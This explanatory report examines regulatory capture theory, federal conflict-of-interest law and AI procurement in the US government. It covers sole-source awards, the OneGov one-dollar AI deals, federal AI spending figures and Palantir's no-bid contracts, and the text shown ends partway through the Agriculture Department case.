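# Government contracts and political ties in the US AI industry: regulatory capture and accountability

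## What regulatory capture means and what federal conflict-of-interest law forbids

The United States government buys products from the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), for uses that range from office software to military systems. It also regulates these companies, for example through controls on the export of advanced chips. Some officials personally own shares in the companies their decisions affect. Since 2025, critics have objected to contracts that agencies awarded without competition, to the Pentagon's exclusion of the AI developer Anthropic from its work, and to the holdings of officials and their families.

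These roles can conflict. An agency that depends on a single supplier has a reason to be lenient when writing or enforcing rules that affect that supplier. A government that is a large customer can also use its purchases to pressure a company without going through the formal rulemaking process. An official who owns shares in a company gains if the government buys more from it or regulates it less, whether or not the public benefits.

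Critics call such dealings "regulatory capture" or "conflicts of interest", often using the terms together, but the two charges need different proof. Capture is a claim about how an industry has influenced public policy over time. A conflict of interest concerns an official's own money, and it can exist even if no company has tried to influence anyone.

### From Stigler to a test of capture

The modern theory of regulatory capture begins with the economist George Stigler's 1971 paper, *The theory of economic regulation*. Stigler attacked the belief that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. He argued that, as a rule, the industry acquires the regulation and gets most of the benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the paper. Later writers attached it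 to him.

Stigler started from the state's power to coerce, which no private firm shares. An industry can use that power to get cash, keep out new rivals, fix prices, or weaken substitutes for its product (butter producers would like margarine suppressed). He thought a strong industry would usually prefer barriers against rivals to cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. He gave the example of American airlines, which received $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies up to 1968, whether or not they carried mail. They soon moved away from competitive bidding for the mail contracts to avoid splitting the money with rivals.

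Stigler's statistical evidence was narrower than his thesis. He compared the weight limits that 48 states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks. Limits were looser where farms had more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (trucks threatened long hauls less) and where a larger share of highways had a good surface. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks. This correlation is consistent with a contest of interests, but it doesn't show what the railroads did. Stigler had more direct evidence for only a few states. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of payload if it served one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. A ProMarket essay written fifty years later by an admirer of Stigler's article lists overclaiming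 first among the article's weaknesses.

Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviewed models in which firms sway regulators through future jobs, the information they supply and coercive pressure. *Regulation and Regulatory Capture* paraphrases his definition of capture as a process by which regulated firms influence and manipulate the authorities that supposedly supervise them. He also called the empirical evidence on capture's causes and consequences "scarce", and eight years later the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss still thought this was broadly correct.

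Their answer was a stricter definition. For Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, capture occurs when regulation, as written or as applied, is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and made to serve the regulated industry instead, through that industry's own "intent and action". Anyone who alleges capture must therefore do three things:

1. State what the public interest requires, in a form that evidence or argument could defeat.
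2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry meant to bring about the move, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

People disagree about what public interest AI regulation should serve. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) reports 17 interviews with AI policy experts, who named 14 different goals for regulating general-purpose AI. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, and other goals included innovation, competitiveness and legal certainty. Someone who puts innovation first and someone who puts safety first can therefore disagree about whether relaxing a rule departs from the public interest. Carpenter and Moss leave such disputes open and ask only that anyone alleging capture commit to a standard for the public interest and defend it.

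The second step requires comparing the policy with what came before it, or with what the standard would have required. Finding somebody who profits is not enough. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll, who observed that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners will almost certainly find some.

Most accusations fail on the third requirement. A firm may benefit from a policy through officials' mistakes, agency drift or coincidence, or because the policy serves both the public and the firm. Showing a motive is not enough either. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone because it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission. As Carpenter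 and Moss note, it proves only that one interested observer expected capture.

A second claim of capture was even less accurate. The Federal Radio Commission refused in 1927 to widen the broadcast band, and later writers blamed established broadcasters who wanted no competition. Moss and Carpenter report in *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of the same volume, that a re-examination of the record found no sign that broadcasters had exerted improper influence. It also found that every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

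Carpenter and Moss concede that a test that demands proof of intent will miss some real capture. It could miss a lot in AI policy because, as Wei and colleagues remark, most information about industry influence is not public. A case that fails the third requirement may be innocent, or the companies may have left no record that outsiders can see.

### Weak, strong and corrosive capture

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is weak if industry influence makes a regulation less useful but still leaves the public better off than it would be without the regulation. It is strong if the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a new policy and a new agency. They express this in terms of a regulation's benefits B, its costs K and the damage C that capture does. Without capture, the regulation is worth having if B − K reaches some threshold η. Capture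 is strong if it brings the net benefit, B − K − C, below η. If the benefits are 100, the costs 60 and the threshold zero, capture that does 25 in damage is weak because a net benefit of 15 remains, while capture that does 50 in damage is strong because it leaves the public with a net loss of 10.

By this measure, an agency could act entirely on the industry's behalf and still be only weakly captured, as long as the public benefited overall. Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is common in the United States and strong capture is rare.

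Stigler worried about rules that shut out competitors. Carpenter and Moss think a different kind of capture has become more common, in which firms get rules weakened, left unenforced or removed. They call this corrosive capture. One method is preemption, in which federal law or action overrides state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators used it to exempt the banks they supervised from state mortgage laws.

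The difference matters for AI policy. Following Stigler, Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that large technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them, so legislators should mostly leave AI to general law on fraud, contract and liability for harm. But if capture can be corrosive, companies may have worked to prevent a rule from being made, and regulating less is not a safe remedy. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in January and February 2024 feared weak or absent regulation more than rules that protect incumbents. Most also thought that US policy on general-purpose AI was not captured at the time, but the interviews took place before the contracts and appointments that have since prompted accusations of capture.

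### Corruption, favouritism and lobbying

Corruption in the narrow sense is the exchange of a bribe for a decision. It can be a means of capture, but Carpenter and Moss think explicit purchases of influence are the exception in the United States, and that unspoken exchanges, through campaign money or later jobs, are far more typical. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz use a formal model to explain why a firm might prefer offering a job to paying a bribe. A bribe is hidden, but when a firm gives a former regulator a well-paid job, every regulator still in office can see that it rewards regulators who favor it. Nobody has to make a promise, so investigators have no agreement to find. Regulators may also adopt the industry's view of the world and sincerely believe that they serve the public by advancing the industry's agenda, which the legal scholar James Kwak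 calls cultural capture. Carpenter and Moss count this as capture only if firms set out to produce it and the public lost by it.

Favouritism, unlike regulatory capture, starts with the official rather than the industry. An official who steers a contract to a friend's company may wrong the taxpayer and the losing bidders, but the company need not have done anything, and the rest of its industry may be worse off. A single award also doesn't meet the condition that capture occur "consistently or repeatedly".

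Ordinary lobbying is harder to separate from capture, since it supplies the "action" in the third requirement. It becomes capture when it succeeds and the public is worse off as a result. Wei and colleagues treat some industry participation as inevitable and even desirable, because companies know things about AI systems that officials do not. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose work Moss and Carpenter summarise, shows that in a very complex field, a regulator who honestly pursues the public interest may still make decisions that seem to favour industry, because the regulator has to get information from industry.

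The concept of regulatory capture extends fairly easily to government purchases. All these writers discuss regulation, which doesn't usually include purchases, but the word can be read as government action in general. Stigler counted subsidies and mail contracts among the things an industry wants from the state, and Wei and colleagues use "regulatory capture" for influence on legislatures, courts and the White House as well as on regulatory agencies. By the same test, someone alleging capture in contracting would have to show that the industry's efforts repeatedly led agencies to give up the public interest, which might lie in a fair price, a working product and the freedom to change suppliers.

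### The conflict-of-interest statute

Federal law has no offence of "capture", but it does have rules for individuals. The central rule for officials with investments is section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which Congress enacted in 1962. An executive branch official commits a crime by taking part "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" in which the official knows he or she has a financial interest. Taking part includes approving, recommending, investigating and giving advice, so an adviser who signs nothing can still break the law. The offence requires neither a bribe nor any loss to the government.

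The section requires a connection between the matter and the financial interest. *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, an ethics office's summary of the section, describes this connection as a close causal link, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2635.601* uses the phrase "direct and predictable effect" on the financial interest. Prosecutors seldom use the section. TRAC Reports, which tracks federal prosecutions, lists two prosecutions under it for fiscal year 2026.

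Section 208 applies only to a "particular matter". The Department of Health and Human Services' *Definition of Particular Matter* explains the term as a decision or action focused on specific persons, or on an identifiable class of them such as an industry. It does not include broad policy directed at a large and diverse group. *The Nettlesome Question of Particular Matters of General Applicability* (2014), a handout from the Office of Government Ethics, distinguishes matters that involve specific parties from those that affect a whole class. A contract with one AI company is a particular matter involving specific parties. A rule for all makers of advanced chips is a "particular matter of general applicability", because it names no party but focuses on a discrete class, and section 208 covers it too. A plan to raise productivity across the whole economy would probably be too broad, even if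 AI companies stood to gain from it. An official who holds AI shares may therefore work lawfully on the general direction of policy but commit a crime by working on the measures that carry it out.

The official's own shares are not the only ones that count. The section treats several other people's interests as if they were the official's:

- a spouse or minor child;
- a general partner in business;
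- an organisation that the official serves as officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee;
- anyone with whom the official is negotiating about a future job or has an arrangement for one.

Section 208's list does not include adult children, parents, siblings or friends. If an official's grown son owns part of a company that bids for a contract, the section does not bar the official from taking part in the decision for that reason alone.

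Some holdings are small enough to be exempt. The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the general limit for securities from $5,000 to $15,000. An official whose holdings exceed the limit can ask for a waiver, which is written permission to work on the matter despite the interest. The official must first fully disclose the interest to the person responsible for his or her appointment, who must then determine in writing, before the work begins, that the interest is too slight to be "deemed likely to affect the integrity" of the official's services to the government. The White House gave waivers to David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

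The test for granting a waiver relies heavily on the judgement of the person applying it, who is often a colleague of the official seeking the waiver. Under a standing executive order, the president's counsel decides on waivers for White House staff. A 1989 amendment required agencies to send their waivers to the Office of Government Ethics, whose director was to make them all public. Congress changed this in 1990. Outsiders who want to check the reasoning behind a waiver must now request a copy from the agency that granted it, and the agency may withhold anything exempt under freedom-of-information law.

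### Temporary officials and the president

A special government employee is a temporary official whom the government expects to serve at most 130 days in a year and who may keep a private job. The category lets agencies recruit people who would not give up a career for a short appointment. Section 208 applies in full to special government employees, and it counts an employer's interests as the official's own. A temporary adviser who still runs an AI company must therefore stay out of particular matters that affect the company, even if the adviser owns no shares in it.

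The law is looser for special government employees in other respects. Section 209, which forbids officials to take a private salary for their government work, exempts them. Those who sit on formal advisory committees can also get a waiver more easily. The appointing official has to certify only that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict, and does not have to find that the interest is insubstantial.

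Presidents are exempt from the conflict-of-interest statutes that cover other executive-branch officials, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Bought Nvidia Stock One Week Before His Own Government Approved* reports. The usual defence is that nobody else can take over the decisions that the Constitution gives to the president. A president may therefore own shares in a company and decide a question on which its profits depend without breaking any conflict-of-interest law.

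Under the STOCK Act of 2012, a president must still disclose individual securities trades but is free to make them. The reports come after the trades and give values only in broad bands, such as $1 million to $5 million. The report President Trump certified on 8 May 2026 covers 3,642 transactions from the first three months of the year and does not identify who placed the orders. Readers can use such reports to match trades with official decisions by date, but not to determine whether one influenced the other.

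### A worked example

Suppose the head of technology at a federal agency owns $1 million of shares in a publicly traded AI company. The company bids for an $80 million contract with the agency, and her job is to recommend a winner. The contract is a particular matter involving specific parties, her recommendation would be personal and substantial participation, and her holding is more than sixty times the $15,000 limit. Making the recommendation would therefore be a crime, even if she recommended a competitor. The same would be true if the shares belonged to her husband or her sixteen-year-old daughter, but section 208 would not prohibit it if they belonged to her twenty-five-year-old son.

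She can keep the shares and recuse herself, which means leaving the contract to someone else and giving no advice on it. That is easy for one contract. But she would also have to stay out of work on any rule aimed at AI developers as a class, and if AI makes up most of her job, the agency would have a head of technology who cannot do much of her work.

She may work on the contract once she has sold her shares, provided that nobody else on the statutory list holds any. She need not sell all of them, because a remaining holding of $14,000 would fall under the exemption.

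An official who owns $1 million of shares in a company that could win a contract can also ask her superior for a waiver under Section 208, which sets no dollar limit for waivers. The decision depends on what the superior chooses to measure. She stands to gain $5,000 if the contract would probably raise the share price by half a per cent, or $200,000 if the company is small and the price would rise by a fifth. The superior could also compare the holding with her total wealth, and would then find it easier to clear her the richer she is, since the shares are 80 per cent of a $1.25 million fortune but only half a per cent of a $200 million one.

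## How the federal government buys AI, and how much of it without competition

The technology chief in that example had competing bids to judge, which is the normal way to buy under federal law. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 requires agencies to seek "full and open competition", in which any responsible company may make an offer. Agencies apply the act through the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for purchases. But the act allows exceptions, and some purchases fall outside it. These ways of buying differ in how much competition they involve and how much the public can find out afterwards.

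Competition should lower prices and improve products, and it makes favouritism harder, but it takes time. The Pentagon's high-value competitive purchases from fiscal 2019 to 2022 took an average of 322 days from the call for offers to the award, according to an audit described in the Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards* (2026). An AI developer may replace its leading model more than once in that time. After a competed award, anyone can look up the call for offers and the award notice on SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, but the companies' proposals generally stay confidential.

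### Sole-source awards

A sole-source or no-bid contract goes to one company without an invitation to others. The act permits this on seven grounds, of which four are the most likely to apply to AI:

- only one responsible company can supply what the agency needs, and no other product would do;
- the need is so urgent that the government would suffer serious injury if it had to invite more offers;
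- a public call for offers would itself reveal something that compromises national security;
- a statute authorises the award, as it does for some follow-on work by small companies that have held federal research awards.

The other three grounds concern industrial and research capacity, international agreements, and an agency head's finding that the public interest requires the award. An agency can't use the national security ground merely because the work is classified.

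Agencies rely mostly on the first ground, which covered more than $199 billion of the nearly $271 billion they committed under all seven in fiscal 2025. In a software example from the Congressional Research Service, the Army Corps of Engineers awarded a contract for HURREVAC, a program that helps officials plan hurricane evacuations, to the "only vendor with technical operational knowledge of the program". The ground also covers follow-on contracts for highly specialised equipment, if a new supplier would cause unacceptable delay or duplicate costs that competition would not recover. At the Pentagon it extends to highly specialised services. An agency can therefore lawfully skip competition because of its own earlier choice of supplier.

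The agency must normally explain its reasons in a document called a justification and approval. The document must give the legal ground and why it applies, describe the agency's market research, list the companies that expressed interest in writing to the agency, and include a finding that the price is fair and reasonable. Poor planning is not an acceptable reason. Larger contracts need approval from more senior officials. Under *FAR Overhaul*, the interim text that agencies now follow, a contracting officer alone can approve awards of up to $900,000. Awards above that need approval from the agency's competition advocate, whose job is to challenge barriers to competition, and those above $20 million need approval from the head of the purchasing office. The agency's senior procurement executive approves awards of more than $90 million, or $150 million at the Pentagon.

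The agency must post the justification on SAM.gov within 14 days of the award, or within 30 days if the ground was urgency. It first removes the company's proprietary information, and it need not post the document if doing so would create a security risk. The document has to stay online for only 30 days, so it may be gone by the time a reporter hears of the award. Most awards under the statutory ground need no justification.

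### Routes outside the ordinary rules

The Pentagon favours other transaction agreements for much of its AI work. These agreements are exempt from the Competition in Contracting Act and most other contract rules. Companies may still compete for them, but the act does not require the agency to publicly justify an award made without competition.

These agreements are also harder to trace. *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, an article in Poulson's independent newsletter, reports that they do not appear on USASpending.gov, the public website for federal spending. Readers could find them in another federal database, but in late February 2026 its main website began redirecting visitors to SAM.gov, where they need a government login. Poulson gives the example of an OpenAI agreement that news reports widely valued at $200 million. That figure was the ceiling, the most the Pentagon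 could pay. By March 2026, the Pentagon had obligated, or committed, $2 million. A $3.5 million contract to train staff at U.S. Cyber Command had brought OpenAI more money and attracted almost no attention. The official records can also be wrong. A security researcher inserted two fake subcontracts to OpenAI to expose a weakness in the system.

A commercial solutions opening is closer to an open contest. The agency describes a problem, companies propose commercial technology that might solve it, and the agency chooses among them under simplified procedures. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, received $27 million this way in fiscal 2025. That was 40 per cent of the Defense Department's unclassified spending through these openings, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026), so that unclassified total was less than $70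 million. The figures exclude classified awards, which do not appear in contract data.

An enterprise agreement puts one supplier's products on a single long contract that many offices can order from. Defense One's *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (2026) reports that the Army has a ten-year enterprise agreement with Palantir, with a $10 billion ceiling, that consolidated many of the company's existing contracts. Agencies largely consider competition once, at the start, because later orders are exempt from the requirement for full and open competition if the original contract met it or the original justification covers them. The public can see the ceiling and look for individual orders in contract data, but the agency does not have to explain why each order went to that supplier.

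Smaller purchases follow lighter competition rules. The limit is usually $350,000 but rises to $9 million for commercial products, high enough to include many software subscriptions.

### The rewritten regulation

In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to cut the Federal Acquisition Regulation back to provisions that are required by statute or necessary for sound purchasing. The administration says the result will be "clearer, faster, and better aligned with mission needs" (White House, *OMB Advances Revolutionary FAR Overhaul with Formal Publication of Regulatory Changes*, 2026). Agencies have worked under interim texts since 2025 while the formal rules go through public comment.

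The interim text changed little for sole-source awards. The Congressional Research Service found no substantive changes in the chapter on competition, probably because Congress wrote the seven grounds and the duty to justify them into statute. It lists one eliminated paragraph, which required agencies relying on the one-source ground to publish a notice first so that other companies could show they were able to do the work. The new chapter leaves notices to a different part of the regulation, but agencies must still consider any offer or statement of capability they receive and state in the justification whether they published a notice.

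The largest sole-source award that a contracting officer can approve rose from $750,000 to $900,000 in a routine inflation adjustment (Federal Register, 2025). The formal rules proposed in June 2026 would raise that limit to $10 million at the Pentagon, under a change that Congress made in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, but leave it at $900,000 at most other agencies, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). Agencies would also no longer have to publicly announce awards of more than $5.5 million, although they would still post them on SAM.gov.

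Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) describes the new competition chapter as a simplification that leaves policy and procedures substantively the same. That is fair for civilian agencies, but at the Pentagon, a $9 million AI contract that now needs the competition advocate's approval would need approval only from the officer who awards it. The rules were not yet final in September 2026, when the government published a second set of proposals. A third was still to come, according to *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026).

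### OneGov and the one-dollar deals

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services on behalf of other agencies. Through its OneGov programme, it negotiates a single deal with a software company for the whole government to use. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that ChatGPT would be available for $1 per agency, and Anthropic offered Claude at the same price. Agencies order through GSA's multiple award schedule, a standing catalogue of suppliers. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), purchases that follow the schedule's procedures count as competitive, so a OneGov order would not normally appear in figures for no-bid awards.

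The current offers are public. The prices below come from GSA's *Buy SI* page, last updated on 25 November 2026. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. Developers measure use in tokens, which are small pieces of text.

| Product | Price | Until |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 50% off tokens | December 2028 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 40% off tokens | January 2029 |
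| Gemini (Google) | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| Grok (xAI) | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 |

It has been harder to find out what agencies will pay after an offer ends. In August 2026, a month before the first ChatGPT and Claude deals expired, GSA had not announced a plan to renew them, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). A reseller stated on its page only that Gemini customers would have to renew at a per-user price.

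Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, argues that the low prices hide the real cost. FedScoop reports her view that even if agencies do not become technically tied to one product, their staff get used to it, save projects in it and arrange their work around it. When the promotional price ends, an agency that wants to leave must undo months of habit as well as pay for a replacement, and the supplier can charge more because it knows this. Tillipman adds that the FAR warns against suppliers who bid below cost to win business. Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) reports that the software company Ask Sage raised lock-in, among other objections, when it filed protests against the two deals. Ask Sage has a commercial interest, since it sells agencies help with using AI products.

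There is a precedent for offering AI to federal agencies at token prices. After a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s, Microsoft offered agencies free security upgrades for a limited time. ProPublica found that once agencies had installed them, switching to a competitor was so cumbersome and costly that they had little choice but to pay the higher subscription fees. A former Microsoft salesperson called the plan successful "beyond what any of us could have imagined". Microsoft says its only goal was to meet an urgent request from the administration for better security. The comparison with AI is imperfect because replacing security software across an agency is harder than moving staff to another chatbot, and several chatbots were available at token prices at the same time.

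GSA responds that the deals save money and let agencies try a product before committing to a long purchase. It puts the savings from OneGov at about $1.68 billion, $1.4 billion of it from AI, and says roughly 3.5 million federal employees have gained access to AI tools. Laura Stanton, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, argues that agencies lose bargaining power when they buy separately and that OneGov restores it. The first ChatGPT deal also lasted only about a year. Its successor runs for 27 months from October 2026 but has no access fee or minimum order, so an agency can stop using the product and owe nothing more.

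The savings figure is hard to assess. It works out at $400 for each employee with access, but GSA did not say in its announcement what price it used for comparison. If agencies would otherwise have bought fewer subscriptions, or none, they saved less. The new terms also shift some risk to the agencies, since token-based bills grow with use, and GSA warns them that such costs "can grow quickly". A 50 per cent discount would protect them less if OpenAI raised its list price.

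GSA had always presented the one-dollar price as temporary, and critics were right that it would not last. What agencies do next could show whether they have become dependent on ChatGPT. Until February 2027, an agency can get Gemini for 47 cents, but it has to pay for each use of ChatGPT. If most agencies that started with ChatGPT stay with it, they may be locked in, or they may think it is the better product. Determining which would require an estimate of what it would cost them to switch, and GSA has not published one.

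### How much AI the government buys

The most detailed public count is in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, a study for the Brookings Institution by Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026). They searched a commercial database for new federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description and found 1,743 for September 2023 to March 2026. Agencies had committed ("obligated") $7.2 billion to these contracts, about 8 per cent of their potential value of $91.8 billion. Most of that potential value is in contracts that price each order separately, and agencies may never place many of those orders.

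The Defense Department held 1,319 of the contracts, or 76 per cent, followed by the Department of Health and Human Services with 134 and NASA with 71. The Defense Department's share of potential value was 98.9 per cent, but that figure depends heavily on a few contracts with very large ceilings. A single agreement the size of the Army's with Palantir would make up more than a tenth of the total potential value.

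Large firms, including Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC, dominate federal AI contracts by value, according to Dawson, Denford and Desouza (2026), in *Federal AI Spending in 2026*. None of these five is known mainly for developing general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT or Claude. Yet 87 per cent of suppliers hold only one or two contracts, which the researchers see as the sign of a healthy market that is still developing. Many companies can win a contract, but winning a small one is no evidence that a company could compete for the largest.

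Their growth figures need more caution. Denford and colleagues report that obligations rose by 966 per cent from their previous count, but that count covered about 20 months and the new one about 30. Obligations per month grew roughly sevenfold, rather than the nearly elevenfold implied by the published figure. At least one of the earlier numbers is also wrong, because they include 657 Defense Department contracts in a batch of 489.

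A keyword search finds some contracts that mention AI only in passing and misses others that include it under another name. A company that runs an agency's computer systems may supply an AI model as one component, and the contract's description might not mention it. Classified contracts are missing from public data, and the researchers do not say whether they counted other transaction agreements. Their total could therefore be higher or lower than actual federal spending on AI.

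### The share awarded without competition

Denford and colleagues found that open competition was by far the most common approach, though agencies awarded "a significant number" of AI contracts without it. They count contests that exclude some companies, such as those reserved for small businesses, as competitive. Small-business set-asides made up about a third of the contracts. The researchers think agencies probably skipped competition because only one firm could supply the AI product. That is plausible for some of the awards, but agencies can also skip competition when the need is urgent or a statute allows it.

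Defense One reported that no-compete contracts rose to 14.8 per cent of all federal awards, not only those for AI, in the first half of 2026, from 12.6 per cent a year earlier. The figures come from Washington Technology's *Sole-source awards are down, but their share of the pie is not* (2026) and are shares of the number of awards made from 1 January to 29 July. Agencies made 20 per cent fewer no-compete awards than in the same months of 2025, but the share rose because the total number of awards fell by 32 per cent.

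The share of dollars going to no-compete awards, however, fell from 25.3 per cent in the first seven months of 2025 to 23.3 per cent in the same months of 2026. These figures may still change, because the Defense Department, which makes most of the largest no-compete awards, reports its contracts late.

The Congressional Research Service gives a higher share for fiscal 2025, with $278 billion of $793 billion, or 35 per cent, awarded without full competition. The share has stayed between 31 and 38 per cent since fiscal 2015, so buying without full competition long predates the current administration. The dollar figures in the two estimates cover different periods and were counted differently, so neither should be read as a continuation of the other. The true share could be higher because the Congressional Research Service treated a contract as fully competed if its record named no exception.

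Agencies committed $18.4 billion under the urgency exception to competition requirements in the first half of fiscal 2026, compared with $4 billion in all of fiscal 2025. The Department of Homeland Security accounted for 92 per cent of the $18.4 billion.

None of these government-wide figures separates out AI. The AI contracts that Denford and colleagues found come to about $2.9 billion a year in obligations, less than half a per cent of federal contract spending, so the overall share awarded without competition would hardly change whether agencies competed all of them or none. Data on individual companies are more informative. Roughly half of the $3.2 billion that agencies have committed to Palantir since 2024 came through no-compete contracts, according to Defense One.

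## Palantir's no-bid contracts

In 2016 Palantir sued the Army for planning a purchase in a way that excluded its product, and two courts agreed with the company. Ten years later, Palantir gets about half of its recorded federal money through contracts that no other company could bid on. Agencies defend some of these awards with arguments much like the ones the Army made in that case.

### The lawsuit against the Army

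The dispute concerned the Distributed Common Ground System, the Army's main network for processing intelligence. In December 2015 the Army invited bids to develop a new data system for the network, under a contract that would reimburse the developer's costs. Palantir already sold a finished product, Gotham, at a fixed price. It did not have the accounting procedures the contract required, so it could not make a valid offer.

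Palantir relied on the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, which requires agencies to buy commercial products "to the maximum extent practicable". Before inviting bids, an agency must research the market and then determine whether a commercial product meets its needs, could be modified to meet them, or would meet them if the agency made reasonable changes to its requirements.

In *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States*, the trial judge (Horn, 2016) recounted what the Army knew when it advertised the contract. A study the Army commissioned in 2014 suggested starting with commercial products. In July 2015, an Army analysis gave its best rating to a mix of commercial and government software. Yet the Army's market research report concluded that same month that the system could not be bought commercially. The report listed three features as missing from all commercial products, without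 discussing any product.

Horn barred the Army from awarding the contract as advertised. She found a public interest in "honest, open, and fair competition" because it gets the government better value in the long term. The Army had argued that delay would harm national security, but it also expected the contract to run for six years, and Horn was not persuaded.

The government lost again on appeal. In *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018), the Federal Circuit accepted that no rule requires an agency to write down its determination about commercial products. But a court must be able to see the reasons, and the Army had given almost none. On 1 July 2016, the day after Palantir sued, the Army signed a formal determination that no commercial product would meet its needs. Schooner wrote in *Commercial Products and Services* that the decision seemed to give new "vitality and urgency" to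 the old duty to research the market, though he asked in the subtitle whether it was much ado about nothing.

The two courts required only that the Army consider commercially available products. Neither found that Gotham was the best product or ordered the Army to buy it. The Army later picked Palantir for the initial delivery of the network, according to MuckRock's *Army names Silicon Valley’s data mining company Palantir to lead battlefield intelligence*.

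An agency must also research the market when it wants to buy from Palantir alone, because it has to show that it looked for other suppliers. Palantir now benefits from the kind of reasoning the Army used in 2015, when it decided to give every order under the planned contract to a single winner. The Army reasoned that more competition would "interrupt development, ultimately increase price, and cause schedule slippages".

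Palantir still argues that agencies must consider commercial products when it is the outsider. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the company filed a protest against the Defense Intelligence Agency over MARS, a data system the agency has spent eight years developing. Palantir claims that the agency is wasting money and breaking the law by refusing to consider a commercial product. The agency replied that it built MARS mainly from commercial software, in a modular design. A senior White House official told Axios that "swift action" to let any company compete would not be surprising, and that the defence secretary himself could cancel the programme. The official was calling for competition, but doing so during a legal dispute also pressured the agency to give Palantir what it wanted.

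### The present contracts

GovTribe, a company that compiles contract data, puts federal commitments to Palantir since 2024 at $3.2 billion, which is probably too low. Defense One reports that Palantir earned $809 million from federal contracts in the second quarter of 2026, a quarter of GovTribe's total for more than two and a half years. Revenue and commitments are different measures, but the gap suggests that the public data omit a lot of money, such as payments for classified work or payments through other contractors. Nobody outside the government can tell how much of the omitted money agencies awarded competitively.

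The largest agreement, worth $10 billion, is with the Army and dates from the summer of 2025, although Defense One's August 2026 reference to "a July award" could suggest 2026. Jamison (2026) reports in *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027* that the agreement merged 75 contracts into one to speed up delivery and end the fees that resellers added. Those are real savings, but the merger also removed dozens of chances for the Army to invite competing bids as old contracts expired.

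The Pentagon has also made a longer commitment to Maven, a Palantir system that combines military data and helps commanders identify targets. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg decided to make it a "program of record", with its own established place in the budget. He said this would bring "stable funding" and let the military integrate the system throughout its operations (DefenseScoop, 2026). The Business Standard's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* describes this as locking in long-term use of Palantir's technology. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested more than $1.5 billion to give more of its staff access to Maven.

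Palantir worked for the immigration agencies well before the current administration. In 2014 it told the Army that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was already a customer. Mathews (2025), writing about the company's work for ICE and the agency that handles visas and citizenship, quotes chief executive Alex Karp as saying that the two political issues he cared about were immigration and military deterrence. "On those two issues, this president has performed," Karp said. In April 2026 the watchdog group American Oversight sued ICE and four other agencies over their use of Palantir systems for surveillance and analysis of personal data.

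Politics could explain why ICE wants more of such software, but ICE also has an ordinary legal argument for a follow-on contract. After more than a decade with Palantir, it can easily say that a new supplier would cause unacceptable delay.

Palantir won some large awards through competition. In 2024, it beat the weapons maker RTX to a $178 million contract for trucks that process targeting data, according to Axios' *Palantir's $10 billion Army contract continues its D.C. win streak* (2025).

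### The Agriculture Department's justification

Palantir's best-documented no-bid award is from the Department of Agriculture (USDA), which posted a notice in December 2025 that it would buy from Palantir alone to carry out its National Farm Security Action Plan. The agreement has a ceiling of $300 million over three years. One of its main projects, "One Farmer, One File", will merge the records that three USDA agencies keep on each farmer.

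USDA bought from the General Services Administration's standing catalogue, so it wrote a "limited-source justification", the catalogue's equivalent of the justification and approval. In a summary of the document, USDA gives three main reasons:

- Palantir's software already had the security approvals that government cloud services need, and a supplier without them would cause delay.
- It was already integrated with USDA's systems.
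- Market research had found no other company with the same combination of large-scale data merging and real-time analysis.

The first reason is the easiest to check, because the government publishes a list of cloud products that have its main civilian approval. That reason would justify excluding only companies that lacked the approvals.

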